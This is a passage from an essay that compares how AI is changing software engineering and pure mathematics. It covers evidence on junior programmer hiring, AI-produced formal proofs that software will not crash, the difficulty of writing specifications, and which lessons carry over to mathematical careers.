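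Fortune (2026) reports that critics immediately proposed other causes. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, and others pointed to remote work, the pandemic or overhiring by technology companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. Young workers' employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes this gap, and adjusting for remote work reduces it to about 15 points.

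Adjusting for education cuts the gap more, to 9 points. This result is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have harmed graduates' prospects separately from AI, or AI may mainly affect graduates because it is good at what universities teach.

The researchers answer the over-hiring objection by showing that the gap remains when they leave out computer occupations and technology firms. This is good evidence that something happened outside the technology industry too. But it doesn't show how much over-hiring contributed to the losses among programmers, who matter most for a comparison with mathematicians. A tax change in 2022 also stopped American companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software, which may have discouraged them from hiring programmers.

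Part of the fall also reversed an earlier boom. Early in the pandemic, employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It later fell about 30 points on the same measure, so the reversal doesn't explain the other 17 points.

A more serious problem is that the payroll data may exaggerate what happened nationally. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 in a large government survey, where the true figure could have been zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, traces most of the discrepancy between the two sources to education, health care and public administration. If that is right, the payroll figures may be more reliable for programmers than for the country as a whole.

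Evidence from job advertisements gives less support to the AI explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a study by Lambert and Schindler, who used advertisements and online professional profiles and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. But AI may have made advertisements a less reliable guide to hiring by leading employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling.

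AI has therefore probably reduced the hiring of junior programmers, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. We can infer even less about mathematicians from these data. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians first among the most exposed occupations, but that ranking describes what AI could do, not how many people have lost work. American occupational statistics also count mathematics professors as teachers, so the "mathematicians" in them mostly work for companies and government.

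Code may also have become weaker evidence of a young programmer's ability. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) studied open-source projects at American public companies around the launch of Copilot. Senior developers became more productive, while juniors created more valuable projects. Ye suggests that juniors moved towards creative work because ordinary code no longer showed how good they were. Early-career mathematicians face a similar problem with credit for proving theorems, but a hiring committee needs longer to judge a new definition than an employer needs to judge a new program.

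### Proving that software will not crash

Programmers usually look for errors by testing. One method, called fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Fuzzing can never try every possible input, because even a 20-byte input has more than 10⁴⁸ possible values. A formal proof can cover every input at once, just as a proof about even numbers doesn't have to check them one by one.

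Smith (2026) points out in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that such proofs were until recently too expensive for almost everyone. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and a company called Theorem did something similar for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The companies turned existing fuzzing tests into formal statements, and Claude proved them for the compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs.

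The proofs use Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. They total about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

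EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers 239 ways of running the libraries' code, on inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux. Within those limits, the program will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, but its answers could still be wrong.

For example, suppose a program should sort a list of names but always returns an empty list. It satisfies a specification that requires only that it never crash. It also satisfies a stricter one that requires the output to be in alphabetical order, because an empty list counts as ordered. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same names as the input. Rocq's checker cannot detect that this condition is missing, so a person has to do a statement check, as in mathematics.

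Software proofs usually leave people with much more to check than mathematical proofs do. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported on 10 November that Google DeepMind's agents had proved important security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging system. The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs, which depend on about 26,000 lines describing the security properties and how the processor behaves. Lean's kernel cannot confirm that these descriptions are right. By contrast, the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a few lines using a library that experts have already examined.

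Some software has no exact written description of what it should do. According to Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, the programming language Python has a manual but no precise definition. In practice, "Python" means whatever the standard program for running it does. Their AI agents have been copying that program into Lean function by function and testing each copy against the original. The agents have completed about 16% of the program, producing 613,318 lines of Lean and 418 bug reports.

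Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that proofs could replace much human code review, because a program can reject any invalid proof that AI produces. The hard part would then be specifying what the code should do. Tolmach and Klaus, in *The proof is in the spec* (2026), say specification has already become the hard part. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress how much expertise remains necessary, but evidence from the Signal and Python projects supports their claim.

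Mathematicians therefore have an advantage in checking, though not for every theorem. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that Xena describes is very long, which makes it more like the Signal specification than like the definition of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The two fields side by side

| | Software engineering | Pure mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| How people specify success | Requirements and tests, often incomplete and changing | A precise statement, usually agreed before anyone proves it |
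| How they check it | Tests, human review and AI review; formal proofs are still rare | Referees and, increasingly, complete formal proofs |
| Cost of an error | Crashes, security holes and lost money, though a faulty program may still be useful | Wasted research; a gap that nobody can repair destroys the proof |
| Maintenance | Constant, because users' needs and other software change | None for the theorem; some for its Lean code |
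| Paying customers | Companies and consumers | Very few for theorems; universities and funders pay mathematicians |
| Entry-level work | Small tasks that are useful to the employer from the start | Small research problems that mainly train the student |
| Credit | The employer usually owns the code and judges the work internally | Public, and based on who proved the theorem first |
| Reasons for joining | Often pay and the wish to build things people use | Often curiosity and the wish to understand |

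Gradient Flow's *What mathematicians figured out about AI that most enterprises haven’t* compares the two fields more optimistically. It predicts that mathematicians will spend less time on long derivations and more on choosing problems, much as software engineers have moved from writing individual lines to designing whole systems. Some engineers have made that move, but at He and colleagues' company, much of the additional human work was approving other people's pull requests without comment rather than designing systems.

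### Lessons that carry over

The clearest lesson from software engineering is that when AI saves one person time, someone else often has more work to do. At the company, authors could produce changes faster than reviewers could read them, even though the company employed both and could have planned for it. In mathematics, the people who release AI-generated proofs and the people who referee them usually work for different institutions, so it will be harder to make those releasing proofs limit their output or pay for the checking.

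Counting results will also exaggerate progress. If mathematics follows the pattern that Demirer and colleagues found, proofs will multiply much faster than papers that experts can follow, and results that people use in later work will increase more slowly still. The number of OpenAI's October manuscripts, like a count of pull requests, doesn't show how many of them anyone will use.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them deserve little weight. The developers in METR's study were confident that AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down. A mathematician who feels 50% more productive, as dynomight does, may be right, but there seems to be no randomised trial of AI in mathematical research to confirm it.

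Software firms also show that a field can become harder to enter without mass layoffs. If universities left posts empty rather than dismissing staff, total employment in the profession would change slowly while the job prospects of new PhDs got much worse.

Money may also matter. The company in He and colleagues' study spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026, or more than $10,000 a year. Few mathematics departments could spend that much on every PhD student. If heavy users' large gains depend on this level of access, the free basic subscriptions that AI companies offer academics will not reproduce them.

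### Lessons that do not

Software companies have handled the large increase in code partly by accepting less human scrutiny. Mathematicians may not need to make that compromise over correctness, because formal checking is far more reliable than an AI reviewer. Formalizing a proof can take a lot of computation, and Anthropic used about six billion tokens of AI output to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. But checking correctness should still stop being a bottleneck in mathematics sooner than in most software.

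A company can sell a program that none of its engineers has fully read, as long as it works. Mathematicians want a proof to be correct, but they also want to understand it and learn from it, so they are more likely to run short of people who can explain proofs than of people who can check them.

Growth in software jobs, where it occurs, doesn't imply growth in mathematics jobs. When a program that was too expensive becomes cheaper, a business may buy it to save money, but theorems in pure mathematics seldom have buyers. Evidence from the app stores suggests that even in software, extra supply doesn't quickly lead to extra use.

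Maintenance also gives programmers work that mathematicians can't count on. Every program a company adopts needs someone to repair it when other systems change. A new version may even need a new proof, since the proofs for the 123 libraries apply to particular compiled code. A proved theorem needs no repairs, though people's knowledge of the proof fades as experts retire. Preserving that knowledge takes teaching, and no customer complains when a department stops teaching the proof.

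The fall in junior hiring is a particularly poor guide to PhD places. A firm hires junior programmers partly for the small tasks they can do immediately, so it has less reason to hire them if AI does those tasks more cheaply. Universities admit PhD students to train them and, in many departments, to teach undergraduates, and AI's ability to prove theorems doesn't directly remove either reason. Postdocs are more like junior programmers, because grants often pay them to produce results.

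Programmers and mathematicians also seem to feel differently about using AI. METR struggled to find developers willing to do half their tasks without it, even for pay. One compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Among the early-career mathematicians in the MIT survey, more disliked using AI for research than enjoyed it. People who mainly want the result will be glad of AI's help, but many people became mathematicians because they liked working problems out themselves.
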